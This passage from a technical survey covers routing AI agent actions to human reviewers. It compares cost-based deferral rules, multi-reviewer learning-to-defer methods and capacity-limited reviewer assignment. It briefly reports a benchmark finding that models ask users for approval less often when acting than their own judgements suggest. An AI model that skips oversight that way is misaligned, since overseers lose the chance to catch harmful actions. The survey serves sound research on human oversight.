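A router can send an action to a person because the check's result is uncertain or because a mistake would do great harm. The cost calculation accounts for both. Suppose the check gives a 99.9% probability that an action is safe. If a miss costs 100, allowing the action has an expected cost of 0.10, which is less than the cost of a review. If a miss costs 10,000, because the action would delete the only copy of the customer records, the expected cost is 10 for allowing it and about 5 for blocking it. Asking the better reviewer costs 2.75, less than either. A rule based only on the check's confidence would treat the two cases alike, because the probability is the same in both.

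Practical guides often combine the two reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent consult a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than a set budget. This rule is easy to implement and catches a confident agent about to do something drastic. But it sends every irreversible action to a person, even a harmless email, and ignores whether that person can judge the action.

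Some systems let the agent decide when to ask a person. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test with 156 scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging proposed actions. So a company that only asks a model which actions need approval will probably overestimate how often the model will stop to ask when acting.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that can request human review, partly based on the stakes. The system checks medical cases using language models that play roles such as nurse, pharmacist and specialist. One model picks the roles a case needs, and another assigns them to up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk from low to critical, reports its confidence in that rating, and recommends whether the case should go to a higher tier. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final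 agent combines all the opinions.

The agents' median confidence was higher in cases where the system asked for a human than in cases where it didn't, and most cases with confidence above about 0.9 had a high or critical risk rating. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and conclude that the system was picking out high-stakes cases, not just responding to low confidence. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the confidence score refers to the risk rating, so an agent can have high confidence that a case is critical and escalate it because of that rating. The agents also had instructions to escalate high-risk cases.

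Kim and colleagues also had six doctors work through 20 triage cases, deciding who should get which treatment first. The doctors made their own decisions, then saw the system's reasoning and commented on it. The system alone was right in 8 cases (40%), and the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. With the doctors' feedback, the system was right in 12 cases (60%), and the feedback never turned a right answer into a wrong one. This suggests the combination can do better than either part, but the gain over the system alone is four cases. If feedback were equally likely to help or hurt, four changes would all go the same way about one time in eight.

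The study also didn't test whether the system requested human review in the right cases, because the doctors reviewed all 20. A test of the router would need to compare the cases it picked with, say, the same number picked at random.

### Why similar agents need different amounts of review

The benefit of asking a person also depends on how well the system can identify its own mistakes. *READY or Not* tests this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, and answers below it would go to a person. They used the other half to check whether the system and the person together were reliably right at least 76% of the time.

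OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review and still ended up less reliable. Its confidence predicted its mistakes less well, so people had to review more of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

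The researchers assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received, but nobody reviewed the cases in the study. They calculated that the combination with GPT-5.4 would meet the target only if people resolved at least 80.5% of the cases, and the one with Claude Sonnet 5 only if they resolved at least 67.7%. The assumption matters because the answers a system is least sure of may well be hard for people too.

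Assuming that reviewers have the same success rate on every case also removes the problem that Madras and colleagues raised, because the system then needs only a confidence threshold. Real reviewers would probably do better on some kinds of question than others, and a router that used those differences could reach the same target with less review.

Comparing systems at a single reliability target can mislead. Two other systems had the same accuracy, 66.4%, but the one with the more informative confidence needed far more review (61.9% compared with 33.9%). None of its available thresholds was close to the target, so it had to use a stricter one than necessary. A company choosing an agent should compare how much review each one needs at several reliability targets.

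### Where the theory strains for agents

Learning to defer treats each case separately, but an agent's actions build on one another. Copying a customer list into a temporary folder may be harmless, and so may uploading that folder's contents, but doing both could expose the customer list. A router that evaluates one action at a time can miss the combination.

It can also be applied to the wrong unit of work. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being dangerous. With the costs used above, no single step is worth reviewing. But the plan has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one dangerous step, and if that would cost 100, the expected cost of allowing the whole plan is about 9.5. Reviewing the plan once would cost about 2.6 if the reviewer could judge it as well as a single action, and at the same cost. That assumption is optimistic, but review would still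 have the lower expected cost even if the reviewer were considerably worse at judging the plan.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the timing of deferral during a task as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may provide more evidence about whether the agent needs help but also risks an irreversible step. An agent moving a database could ask for help before copying the data, after testing the copy, or after deleting the original. The reviewer would have the most information after the deletion, but it would be too late to prevent it. Asking between the test and the deletion is probably best. A router has to identify that point in advance, and a rule triggered by a drop in the agent's confidence may miss it.

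Reviewers can also change an action instead of just allowing or blocking it. Suppose a reviewer tells the agent to make a backup before deleting something. If the backup costs 1 and reduces the cost of a miss from 100 to 10, the average cost at a 3% risk is 1.80 including the review, compared with 3.00 for allowing the deletion unchanged. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the deletion is dangerous to suggest a backup. Once someone has thought of it, a rule could add the backup every time without a review, which would lower the average cost to 1.30, slightly less than asking the better reviewer for a verdict.

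A person can also help without taking over the decision. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts learning to defer, where either the program or the person decides, with Learning to Ask, where the program asks a person for extra information when the expected improvement in its answer is large enough. At an approval gate for deleting a database column, the program could ask a developer whether any other program still reads the column, and then decide itself whether to allow the deletion. This would suit people who know one relevant fact but can't judge the whole action.

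Finally, the theory needs a right answer to compare verdicts with. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the doctors agreed moderately well about whether a case needed human oversight, much less about whether the system's recommendation was appropriate, and not at all about how well it had dealt with the safety risks. If doctors differ that much, a router trained on one doctor's answers would learn that doctor's standards. The hospital questions in *READY or Not* partly avoid this problem by allowing "medically ambiguous" as an answer, the correct answer in 27 of the 750 cases. An approval gate could have a similar category for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Those should go to whoever has the authority to settle the question, even if a program could predict what that person would say.

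## Learning which of several reviewers to choose

With one reviewer, a router only has to predict whether that person would do better than the automated check. With ten, it also has to predict which of them would do best on each action, usually from fewer past verdicts per reviewer. Researchers have extended learning-to-defer methods to teams of reviewers, but the standard training method can make the whole system worse as the team grows.

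### The best choice in theory

If all errors count equally, the best rule is only slightly longer than the one for a single reviewer. Let *m* be the probability that the program's most likely answer is right, and let *r*ⱼ be the probability that reviewer *j* is right about cases like this one. The router finds the reviewer with the highest *r*ⱼ and defers to that person when

max *r*ⱼ ≥ *m*.

Otherwise the program answers. Under this rule a larger team can never do worse, because the router can ignore anyone who doesn't help.

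For agent actions, the router should compare expected costs instead. Suppose again that a miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 0.5. Dana blocks 80% of dangerous actions and allows 95% of safe ones. Eli blocks 95% of dangerous actions but allows only 80% of safe ones.

| Chance that the action is dangerous | Allow | Block | Ask Dana | Ask Eli |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1.34 | 1.62 |
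| 10% | 10.00 | 4.50 | 2.73 | 1.90 |

Dana gives more correct verdicts at both levels of risk, so a router that maximises accuracy would always choose Dana. But when an action has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous, choosing Eli gives a lower expected loss. The best reviewer can therefore change with an action's risk, even among actions of the same kind.

### The standard training method

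The router has to learn these probabilities from past cases. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick published the standard method in 2023, and Anqi Mao and colleagues later generalised it. It extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss by giving each reviewer a separate "defer" answer. With three reviewers there are three extra answers: "ask Ana", "ask Ben" and "ask Cara". The loss on each training case is

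−log(share for the true answer) − ∑ log(share for "ask *j*"),

where the sum covers only the reviewers who were right about that case. The system then takes whichever option has the largest share. This version uses the cross-entropy loss. Another, called one-versus-all, trains a separate yes-or-no score for each option.

Both versions are consistent, but that guarantee assumes unlimited data, and the trouble starts when data is limited.

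### Why adding reviewers can hurt

Suppose a program estimates that an action is safe with probability 0.6, dangerous with probability 0.3 and unclear with probability 0.1. Three reviewers are each right about such actions 80% of the time. All the shares have to add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when the network divides every probability by

1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.4.

The target for "safe" falls from 0.6 to 0.18 and the target for "dangerous" falls from 0.3 to 0.09, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09. With 20 such reviewers, the targets would be divided by 17 and the gap would be less than 0.02.

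"Safe" is still twice as likely as "dangerous", so the method works with unlimited data. With limited data, random variation can easily hide a small gap, and the program doesn't learn to tell the answers apart as well. Liu and colleagues call this underfitting. Known remedies for underfitting caused by a review cost don't work here because the cause is different.

In this example the action would go to a reviewer anyway, since each reviewer is right 80% of the time and the program is only 60% sure. The harm comes in cases the program should keep. If the program is 90% sure and each of the three reviewers is still right 80% of the time, the targets are 0.26 for the program's answer and 0.24 for each reviewer. A small training error can then send the case to someone more likely to get it wrong.

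To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. They simulated up to 20 "dog experts", each of whom knew a different set of five breeds. An expert was right about those five 85% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures), was right about other breeds 75% of the time, and guessed on everything else. Each added expert was the best available reviewer for five more breeds, so the system should have improved. The table shows the percentage of images that the system got wrong.

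| Reviewers | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with PiCCE | One-versus-all | One-versus-all with PiCCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| 12 | 46.4 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |

With cross-entropy, the program kept about 89% of the images regardless of team size. Its own accuracy fell as reviewers joined, so it probably made most of the extra errors.

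### PiCCE

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). During training, the organisation knows the true answer and what each reviewer said. For each case, the only reviewer PiCCE includes in the loss is the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one reviewer is right, so it can never exceed 2. In the example above, the gap between "safe" and "dangerous" would be 0.15 with either three or 20 reviewers, provided they make independent errors.

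Networks learn badly from a loss that jumps, so the loss is computed from only the reviewers who were right. It would be simpler to keep whichever reviewer has the highest score, right or wrong, but the loss would then jump whenever the highest score moved from a reviewer who was right to one who was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested PiCCE with labels from real people, using MiceBone, a set of 7,240 microscope images that professional annotators sorted into three categories. Eight of those annotators labelled every image. As the team grew from two of these annotators to all eight, the standard cross-entropy method's error rose from 15.2% to 16.7%, while PiCCE's fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. With all eight, PiCCE also sent people 39% of the images, compared with 56% for the standard method. An approval gate needs both fewer errors and less review, and its few verdicts are closer to MiceBone's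 three categories than to ImageNet's thousand. These results are averages of three runs on one split of the data, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

PiCCE did less well on Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images. Liu and colleagues made a team of eight from two real pathologists and simulated copies of them with independent errors. The standard method's error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% and PiCCE's rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, although the one-versus-all version improved.

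The proof that PiCCE finds the best reviewer assumes that this reviewer adds more than anyone else to the chance that at least one reviewer is right. This assumption can be false when the other reviewers have complementary skills. Suppose the best reviewer is right about 70% of the time on some kind of action. Two others are each right about 65% of the time and are never both wrong. When the best reviewer is wrong, exactly one of these two is right, each equally often. PiCCE's cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the best reviewer has no weight, so the router chooses someone who is right about 65% of the time. Accuracy falls by only about five percentage points, but an organisation that deliberately hires people with complementary skills should check for this.

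*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes another possible failure. If training rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right, it lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. The reviewer who started with the highest score can then keep the lead. PiCCE rewards reviewers in this way, so it may have the same weakness. The paper proposes estimating the program's answer and each reviewer's usefulness separately. In a simulation with up to 24 overlapping reviewers, this method stayed close to the best possible result.

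### Training together or in two stages

All of these methods except the separate estimates train the program and the router together, so the program can be fitted to the cases it will keep. In two-stage training, the organisation first trains or buys the program, then trains only the router. The program is one more reviewer the router can choose.

Two-stage training suits most approval gates better because a company that uses a commercial model as its automated check usually can't retrain it. Two-stage training also lets the company change the team of reviewers without retraining the check. Adding reviewers can't make the check less accurate, though the router may still learn poorly.

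The experiments don't settle which approach is more accurate. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, tested the method of Verma and colleagues on skin-lesion images with nine simulated reviewers. Starting from an already trained program raised accuracy from 84–86%, depending on the network, to about 90%. But those programs had 50 more rounds of training and kept changing while the router learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the program unchanged. On small photographs, starting from a trained program made a negligible difference for that method. It raised a second method's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points on the photographs, but gave no consistent gain on the skin lesions.

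Researchers had already proved bounds for the earlier losses on how many avoidable routing errors remain as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. These bounds apply to limited types of network, but they include an extra term that can stay above zero even when perfect routing is possible. So if a company's chosen type of network includes one that would, together with the reviewers, never make a mistake, training with those losses might still fail to find it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives losses for joint training that avoid this problem, and proves a bound of the earlier kind for one of them. For two-stage training, it proves matching results for two options, and for more than two under further assumptions.

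The loss with the strongest guarantees can make a network learn slowly. With two or more reviewers, the proof excludes the logarithm that most networks train with, and this loss uses 1 − share in place of −log(share). When the right options have a combined share of only 1%, the logarithm pushes the scores toward them with a strength of 0.99, while the replacement pushes with a strength of about 0.01. The network therefore learns slowest where it is most wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* reports slow learning of deferral for a loss of this type. With only a few thousand cases, the loss with the best guarantee may not produce the best router.

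### Too few verdicts to learn from

Standard training needs every reviewer's verdict on every training case, which means 10,000 verdicts for ten reviewers and 1,000 seeded tests. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one reviewer about each case.

Their method keeps a set of candidate routers and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each new case, it picks a reviewer at random, then asks for that person's answer with a probability that depends on how much the remaining routers disagree about the reviewer. If the routers all agree, the answer would add little information, so the method usually doesn't ask. To avoid bias, it weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being collected. For example, if the method picks one of ten reviewers at random and asks with probability one half, the answer gets a weight of 20.

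On ten public data sets, this method was about as accurate as full training while using fewer than 40% as many answers. Much of the saving comes from asking at most one reviewer about each example, which cuts the number of answers by at least half with two reviewers and to less than 4% with 26, as in one of the tests. The accuracy is more informative than the saving, but every reviewer in the tests was simulated. Each was always right about one category and guessed on the rest, and a router needs few examples to learn such a clear pattern.

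The method also assumes that the organisation already knows the true answers. It could spread the organisation's seeded tests across reviewers so that not everyone has to take every test, but it wouldn't reduce the number of tests needed to estimate one person's sensitivity precisely.

### Choosing a reviewer without training a router

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a router. This technique turns a program's single answer into a set of plausible answers. The organisation first runs the program on cases with known answers and sets a threshold so that the set contains the correct answer in, say, 95% of cases. If the set for a new case has one answer, the system accepts it. If the set has several, the system looks for the reviewer who is best at telling those answers apart.

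Suppose the possible answers for an agent action are "harmless", "deletes data", "exposes a password" and "moves money", and the program has narrowed an action down to "harmless" or "exposes a password". The router takes each reviewer's past cases in which both the truth and the reviewer's answer were one of those two, and chooses whoever was right most often. It could choose a security engineer who was right in 45 of 50 such cases, even if a database engineer has a better record over all four categories.

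On small photographs, Bary and colleagues' method was on average within 0.3 percentage points of the best trained method, using 1,500 labelled cases per reviewer instead of 50,000. They estimate that Verma and colleagues' method would need at least 11,400 labels per reviewer to beat it reliably. On skin lesions, Bary and colleagues' method used 840 labels per reviewer instead of 8,000 and was the most accurate with two of three networks. But it sent people 32% to 39% of the images, compared with 7% to 15% for the strongest trained method. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra training the other method's program had received.

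An approval gate raises three problems that didn't arise in these tests. If the only answers are "safe" and "dangerous", every uncertain action gets the same set, containing both answers, so the router always chooses the reviewer with the best overall accuracy. The method becomes useful only when the organisation labels actions by type of danger. The 95% guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a program that always answers "safe" meets the guarantee while missing every dangerous action, so the organisation would have to set a separate threshold for dangerous cases. Finally, the score leaves out past cases in which the reviewer's answer was outside the set, so a reviewer who mistakes most password leaks for data deletion could still get a perfect score for telling leaks from harmless actions.

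Collecting even 840 labels per reviewer would take 420 working days at two seeded tests a day. The method also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at every case with the same true answer, which the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives good reason to doubt.

### Reviewers the router has never seen

A new employee has no record, so under the standard method the organisation would have to collect their verdicts on the training cases and retrain the router.

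L2D-Pop, published by Tailor and colleagues in 2024, trains a router to work with new reviewers. According to Bary and colleagues, the router learns from a population of reviewers and works out how to use a new one from a small set of that person's answers. During training, it can learn which answers tend to go together. If people who notice a dangerous access rule also tend to notice a leaked password, a few answers about access rules can help the router predict whether a new reviewer will notice either problem.

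This uses past reviewers' records much as pooling does for seeded tests and, like pooling, works only if the new person resembles earlier reviewers. A company with 20 reviewers gives the router few people to learn from, and if 18 of them are web developers, the router will learn little about which skills network engineers tend to have together.

The conformal method can also add a new reviewer without retraining. In the skin-lesion tests, it chose among reviewers using 140 answers from each person, 20 for each type of lesion. (The other 700 of the 840 labels were used to choose the method's settings.) At two tests a day, a new employee would finish 140 in 70 working days.

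### When one reviewer gets almost everything

If one reviewer is the best choice for most actions, a router can do fairly well by always choosing that person. It then learns little about when a specialist would be better. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in two-stage training and proposes a method, MILD.

MILD changes how heavily the loss penalises different routing mistakes. It divides each difference in scores by a number roughly proportional to the cube root of how often a reviewer is the best choice. Suppose one reviewer is best for 82% of cases and another for 5%. When the router overlooks the second reviewer by some margin, the penalty is about two and a half times as large as for overlooking the first by the same margin.

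Cortes and colleagues tested MILD on exam questions in mathematics and history, using three language models of different sizes in place of reviewers. The largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. A standard two-stage router sent 99.6% of the questions to that model, while MILD sent 83.3%.

Those figures make the improvement look larger than it was. The system's error rate fell only from 43.8% to 42.5%, well within the variation between runs. A router can send each model the right number of questions and still send it the wrong ones. MILD helped more when using a larger model also carried a penalty. In that case, the standard router sent every question to the smallest model, and MILD reduced the average loss from 0.93 to 0.81.

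The collapse onto one reviewer is probably a bigger problem for an approval gate than these error rates suggest, because a person, unlike a model, has limited time. An organisation can detect it by comparing how often the router chooses each specialist with how often that specialist did best on seeded tests.

### Asking several reviewers

A router can also choose several reviewers for the same action. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, a 2026 conference paper, extends learning to defer from choosing the single best reviewer to choosing the top *k*. A second opinion is more likely to be worth having when the stakes are high and the two reviewers tend to make different mistakes.

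Suppose an action has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and either of two reviewers like Dana can block it. Each reviewer blocks 80% of dangerous actions and allows 95% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, together they block 96% of dangerous actions but allow only about 90% of safe ones.

| Cost of a miss | Block without review | One reviewer | Two, independent errors | Two, identical errors |
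| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.85 | 6.74 | 2.67 | 7.24 |

When the penalty for a miss is 100, adding a second reviewer isn't worth the extra time and false alarms. When the penalty is 1,000, two independent reviewers are much better than blocking every such action, which is better than using one reviewer. Using two reviewers who always make the same mistakes is the worst option.

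The two highest-ranked people may be a poor pair because they may miss the same dangerous actions. A ranking by individual skill could put two network engineers with the same training at the top, even though one of them and a database engineer would catch more together. To choose a good pair, the router needs data on how often two people miss the same dangerous action, and organisations have even less data on that than on each person's own misses.

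### Choosing what the reviewer sees

The right reviewer may still need more information. A list of the programs that read a database column could show a developer that deleting the column is dangerous, but it might not help a sales manager. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a router to choose the reviewer and what information to give them together.

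For each reviewer, the best rule picks the source of extra information that reduces expected losses most after subtracting its price, or no extra information if no source is worth its price. It then compares the reviewers, each with their best option.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that such a router can pick the wrong person if it is trained in an obvious way, by multiplying a loss for choosing the reviewer by a loss for choosing the information. In their example, one reviewer has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without the information. But one version of the combined loss scores each reviewer as twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The first reviewer scores worse because the product includes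 the 0.90 cost of an option that nobody would use.

Their own method compares every option with one fixed reference reviewer who gets no extra information. Suppose the reference is wrong 20% of the time. Another reviewer, given some document, is wrong in 10% of the cases that the reference gets right and 60% of those that the reference gets wrong. The second reviewer's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The method can use every training case to learn how often the reference is wrong, including cases for which nobody obtained the document.

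The gains were small. On a fact-checking task, the average loss, which includes a penalty for obtaining the information, was 0.576 with this method and 0.584 with a standard loss function that treats each pair of reviewer and source as a separate option. On fraud records, the averages were 0.253 and 0.258, respectively. The reviewers in both tests were models, which can take in a retrieved passage at once, whereas a tired person may skip it.

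The idea probably matters more for agent actions than these results suggest, because reviewers often see only a summary that the agent wrote. A router could show a database engineer the full command and someone else a plain description of what would be lost.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

Most of this research has used simulated reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that few large public data sets contain several real people's answers to the same cases. Researchers therefore usually take a standard data set and generate each reviewer's answers. The most common type of simulated reviewer is always right on some categories and guesses on the others.

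That makes routing too easy, because a router that recognises the category can predict exactly how good the reviewer will be. Real database engineers also miss some database problems, especially the hard ones, and a router can't predict which ones from the topic alone.

Some researchers train a model to imitate a reviewer instead. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a fraud-detection data set for learning to defer, warns that such a model may agree with the program too often, because both learn from much of the same information. Both papers therefore favour simulated reviewers whose errors depend on the details of each case. These reviewers are more realistic, but the researchers still decide how the errors arise.

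Some data sets do contain real people's answers. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) lists the first four in this table, and Liu and colleagues describe the other two.

| Data set | Cases | People's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | 2,571 people labelled 200 images each |
| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 photographs | Labels in 16 categories, with several levels of image noise |
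| COMPAS | 1,000 criminal defendants | Predictions of reoffending |
| NIH Chest X-ray | 4,000 X-rays | Several readings per image, for four conditions |
| MiceBone | 7,240 microscope images | Eight people labelled every image |
| Chaoyang | Colon tissue images | Three pathologists labelled every image |

Having many people's labels isn't enough if each person labelled only a few cases. In CIFAR-10H, each person labelled 200 images, or about 20 per category, which is too few to learn much about that person. To make up for this, Bary and colleagues generated extra training labels from people's measured error rates. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) pooled the annotators into three groups, treated each group as one reviewer, and added errors so that each group would have a speciality. In both experiments, the router was therefore trained on a mix of real and artificial labels.

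Of the experiments by Liu, DeSalvo, Bary, Cortes, Montreuil and their colleagues, only the MiceBone test used a full team of real people and their unaltered labels. Its results support the findings that extra reviewers can hurt the standard method and that PiCCE can help. But it is one data set with eight people, and sorting images of bone has little in common with judging a shell command.

None of these experiments had people allow or block agent actions. Testing a router on them would require a few hundred recorded actions with known answers, each judged separately by every reviewer. This test could show whether the router picks the right person for a single action, but not how the agent would respond to a block.

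The comparison should also include a strong simple rule. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* compared its router with a rule that picked a reviewer at random whenever the program was less than 50% sure. Most companies could do better on their first day by sending database actions to the database engineer. A table of each person's estimated sensitivity and specificity for each kind of action, combined with the cost formula, would be harder to beat. With only a few hundred seeded tests, I expect the table would do at least as well as a trained router. When it chose the wrong person, someone could also see why and correct the entry.

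## Sharing out limited reviewer time

A router that picks the best reviewer for each action separately can give one person far more work than they can do. If a database engineer is better than every colleague at reviewing every kind of action, the engineer gets them all. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* makes this criticism of earlier routing methods. Switching to the next-best reviewer once the best one is full prevents the overload, but the engineer's time then goes to whatever arrives first. If 30 refund requests use up the engineer's review time in the morning, a dangerous deletion at noon goes to someone less skilled.

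### Two cases and three aims

Assignment under capacity means choosing reviewers for a whole set of actions together. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the probability that reviewer *j* is right about action *i*, and let *H*ⱼ be the number of reviews that person can do. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the router gives action *i* to reviewer *j*, and 0 otherwise. A router that maximises total accuracy looks for the assignment with the largest

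∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ,

where each action goes to exactly one reviewer (∑ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1) and nobody exceeds their capacity (∑ᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ).

Suppose an engineer correctly judges 90% of database deletions and 99% of refunds. The generalist on call correctly judges 55% of deletions and 60% of refunds. One deletion and one refund need review, and each person has time for one case. A wrong verdict does 100 units of harm on the deletion and 1 unit on the refund.

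| | Engineer takes the deletion | Engineer takes the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected right verdicts | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 | 0.99 + 0.55 = 1.54 |
| Expected cost of errors | 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 | 45 + 0.01 = 45.0 |
| Accuracy on the worse-served case | 60% | 55% |

Maximising total accuracy gives the deletion to the generalist, who is barely better than chance at it, because the engineer's lead over the generalist is 39 percentage points on refunds and only 35 on deletions. Minimising expected cost gives the deletion to the engineer. For that, a mistake on the deletion only has to cost about 1.1 times as much as a mistake on the refund, not 100 times as much. Equalising workloads, as Meta has tried to do among its code reviewers, doesn't settle the question, since both assignments give each person one case.

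Another possible aim is to make the lowest accuracy across the cases as high as possible. Here that also gives the engineer the deletion, but only because of the particular accuracies in this example. If the generalist were right about 50% of refunds instead of 60%, the engineer would get the refund, and the deletion would go to a reviewer who is right 55% of the time. An organisation that wants to protect its worst case should instead minimise the largest expected cost.

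Putting a price on the engineer's time has the same effect as planning both cases together. Suppose the router adds 5 to the cost of any review by the engineer. The deletion then costs 15 with the engineer and 45 with the generalist, while the refund costs 5.01 and 0.40. The router can now pick the reviewer with the lower cost for each case separately, and the engineer gets only the deletion. Any price between 0.39 and 35 would produce the same assignment. Some learning-to-defer methods include a fixed price for each reviewer, but schedules vary and people take days off, so a price that suits a full team will be too low when half of it is away.

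### Protecting the worst-served case

Academic conferences have a similar assignment problem, with up to thousands of papers. Their software typically scores how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper, from 0 to 1, and then maximises the total score. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, give an example in which this sacrifices a paper. Each reviewer can take one paper:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
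| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The highest possible total is 1.5, with paper A going to reviewer 1, B to reviewer 2 and C to reviewer 3. This gives paper B a reviewer with no relevant expertise. Swapping reviewers 2 and 3 lowers the total only to 1.45 and gives every paper a score of at least 0.2. When software maximises the total, papers on unusual subjects are the most likely to get a poorly matched reviewer, because few reviewers know those subjects. The same could happen to an agent's rarest actions.

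When each paper needs one reviewer, the PeerReview4All algorithm works like this:

1. Start with no allowed pairings of reviewer and paper.
2. Allow the pairing with the highest remaining score.
3. Check whether every paper could get a reviewer from the allowed pairings without overloading anyone. If not, return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and assign the papers.

In the example, the algorithm allows all of reviewer 1's pairings and then all of reviewer 3's. Two people still can't cover three papers, so it also allows reviewer 2 to take paper C, with a score of 0.2, and now every paper can have a reviewer. No assignment was possible using only higher scores, so 0.2 is the best achievable minimum. Step 3 uses a maximum-flow calculation to check whether every paper can have a reviewer. The calculation treats the pairings as pipes, with each reviewer's capacity limiting the flow.

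Most conferences want several reviewers per paper, which makes the exact problem too slow to solve at large scale. If each paper needs *λ* reviewers, the algorithm builds *λ* candidate assignments. For each number *κ* from 1 to *λ*, it assigns *κ* reviewers to every paper using the steps above, then repeats the steps to fill the other *λ* − *κ* places. It keeps the candidate whose worst-served paper has the highest total score, fixes that paper's reviewers, and starts again with the remaining papers. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the worst-served paper gets at least 1/*λ* of the best possible score. Most approval gates need only one reviewer per case, and the result is then optimal.

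On reconstructed data from a 2018 machine-learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 potential reviewers, the algorithm gave the worst-served paper a score 25% higher than maximising the total score did (0.15 rather than 0.12), while the average was 2% lower. On data from a 2017 computer-vision conference, maximising the total left at least one paper with a score of 0. PeerReview4All raised the minimum to 0.77, while the average fell from 2.08 to 1.96. But it took about five minutes to assign reviewers to 118 papers at a smaller conference, which is a long time for an agent to wait.

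To test whether better matches between reviewers and papers lead to better decisions, Stelmakh and colleagues had online workers identify the flags of 60 countries. They measured each worker's skill on eight of the ten flags from each region of the world, then assigned each remaining flag to three workers and took a majority vote. Random assignment gave a wrong answer 39.4% of the time, maximising total skill 11.3%, maximising the lowest score 11.0%, and PeerReview4All 10.5%. Maximising the lowest score did slightly worse than PeerReview4All because it optimised only for the worst-served question. Almost all of the improvement over random assignment came from using skill estimates, and the choice among the three methods that used them changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. The researchers expect a bigger difference in peer review, where skills vary more.

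For agent actions, the worst-case aim can also waste the best reviewer's time. If the engineer is right about some obscure action 52% of the time and everyone else is right 50% of the time, the engineer would have to review it under this aim. It would usually be better to block the action and have the engineer review something else.

### DeCCaF: assigning a day's cases

DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, combines estimates of each reviewer's accuracy with limits on their time. Its developers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and at a Portuguese university. The method has four steps:

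1. Train a program on past cases to estimate the probability that a new case is fraudulent.
2. Train one model of the whole team's errors. It takes the details of a case and the identity of a reviewer, and estimates the probability that this reviewer would be right.
3. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, enter how many cases each person can take.
4. Use constraint programming to find the assignment with the highest total probability of right decisions. In constraint programming, the user states the rules a solution must obey and the quantity to maximise, and general-purpose software searches for the best solution it can find.

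The software treats the program as one more reviewer and can assign some cases to it. In the tests, giving the search more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results.

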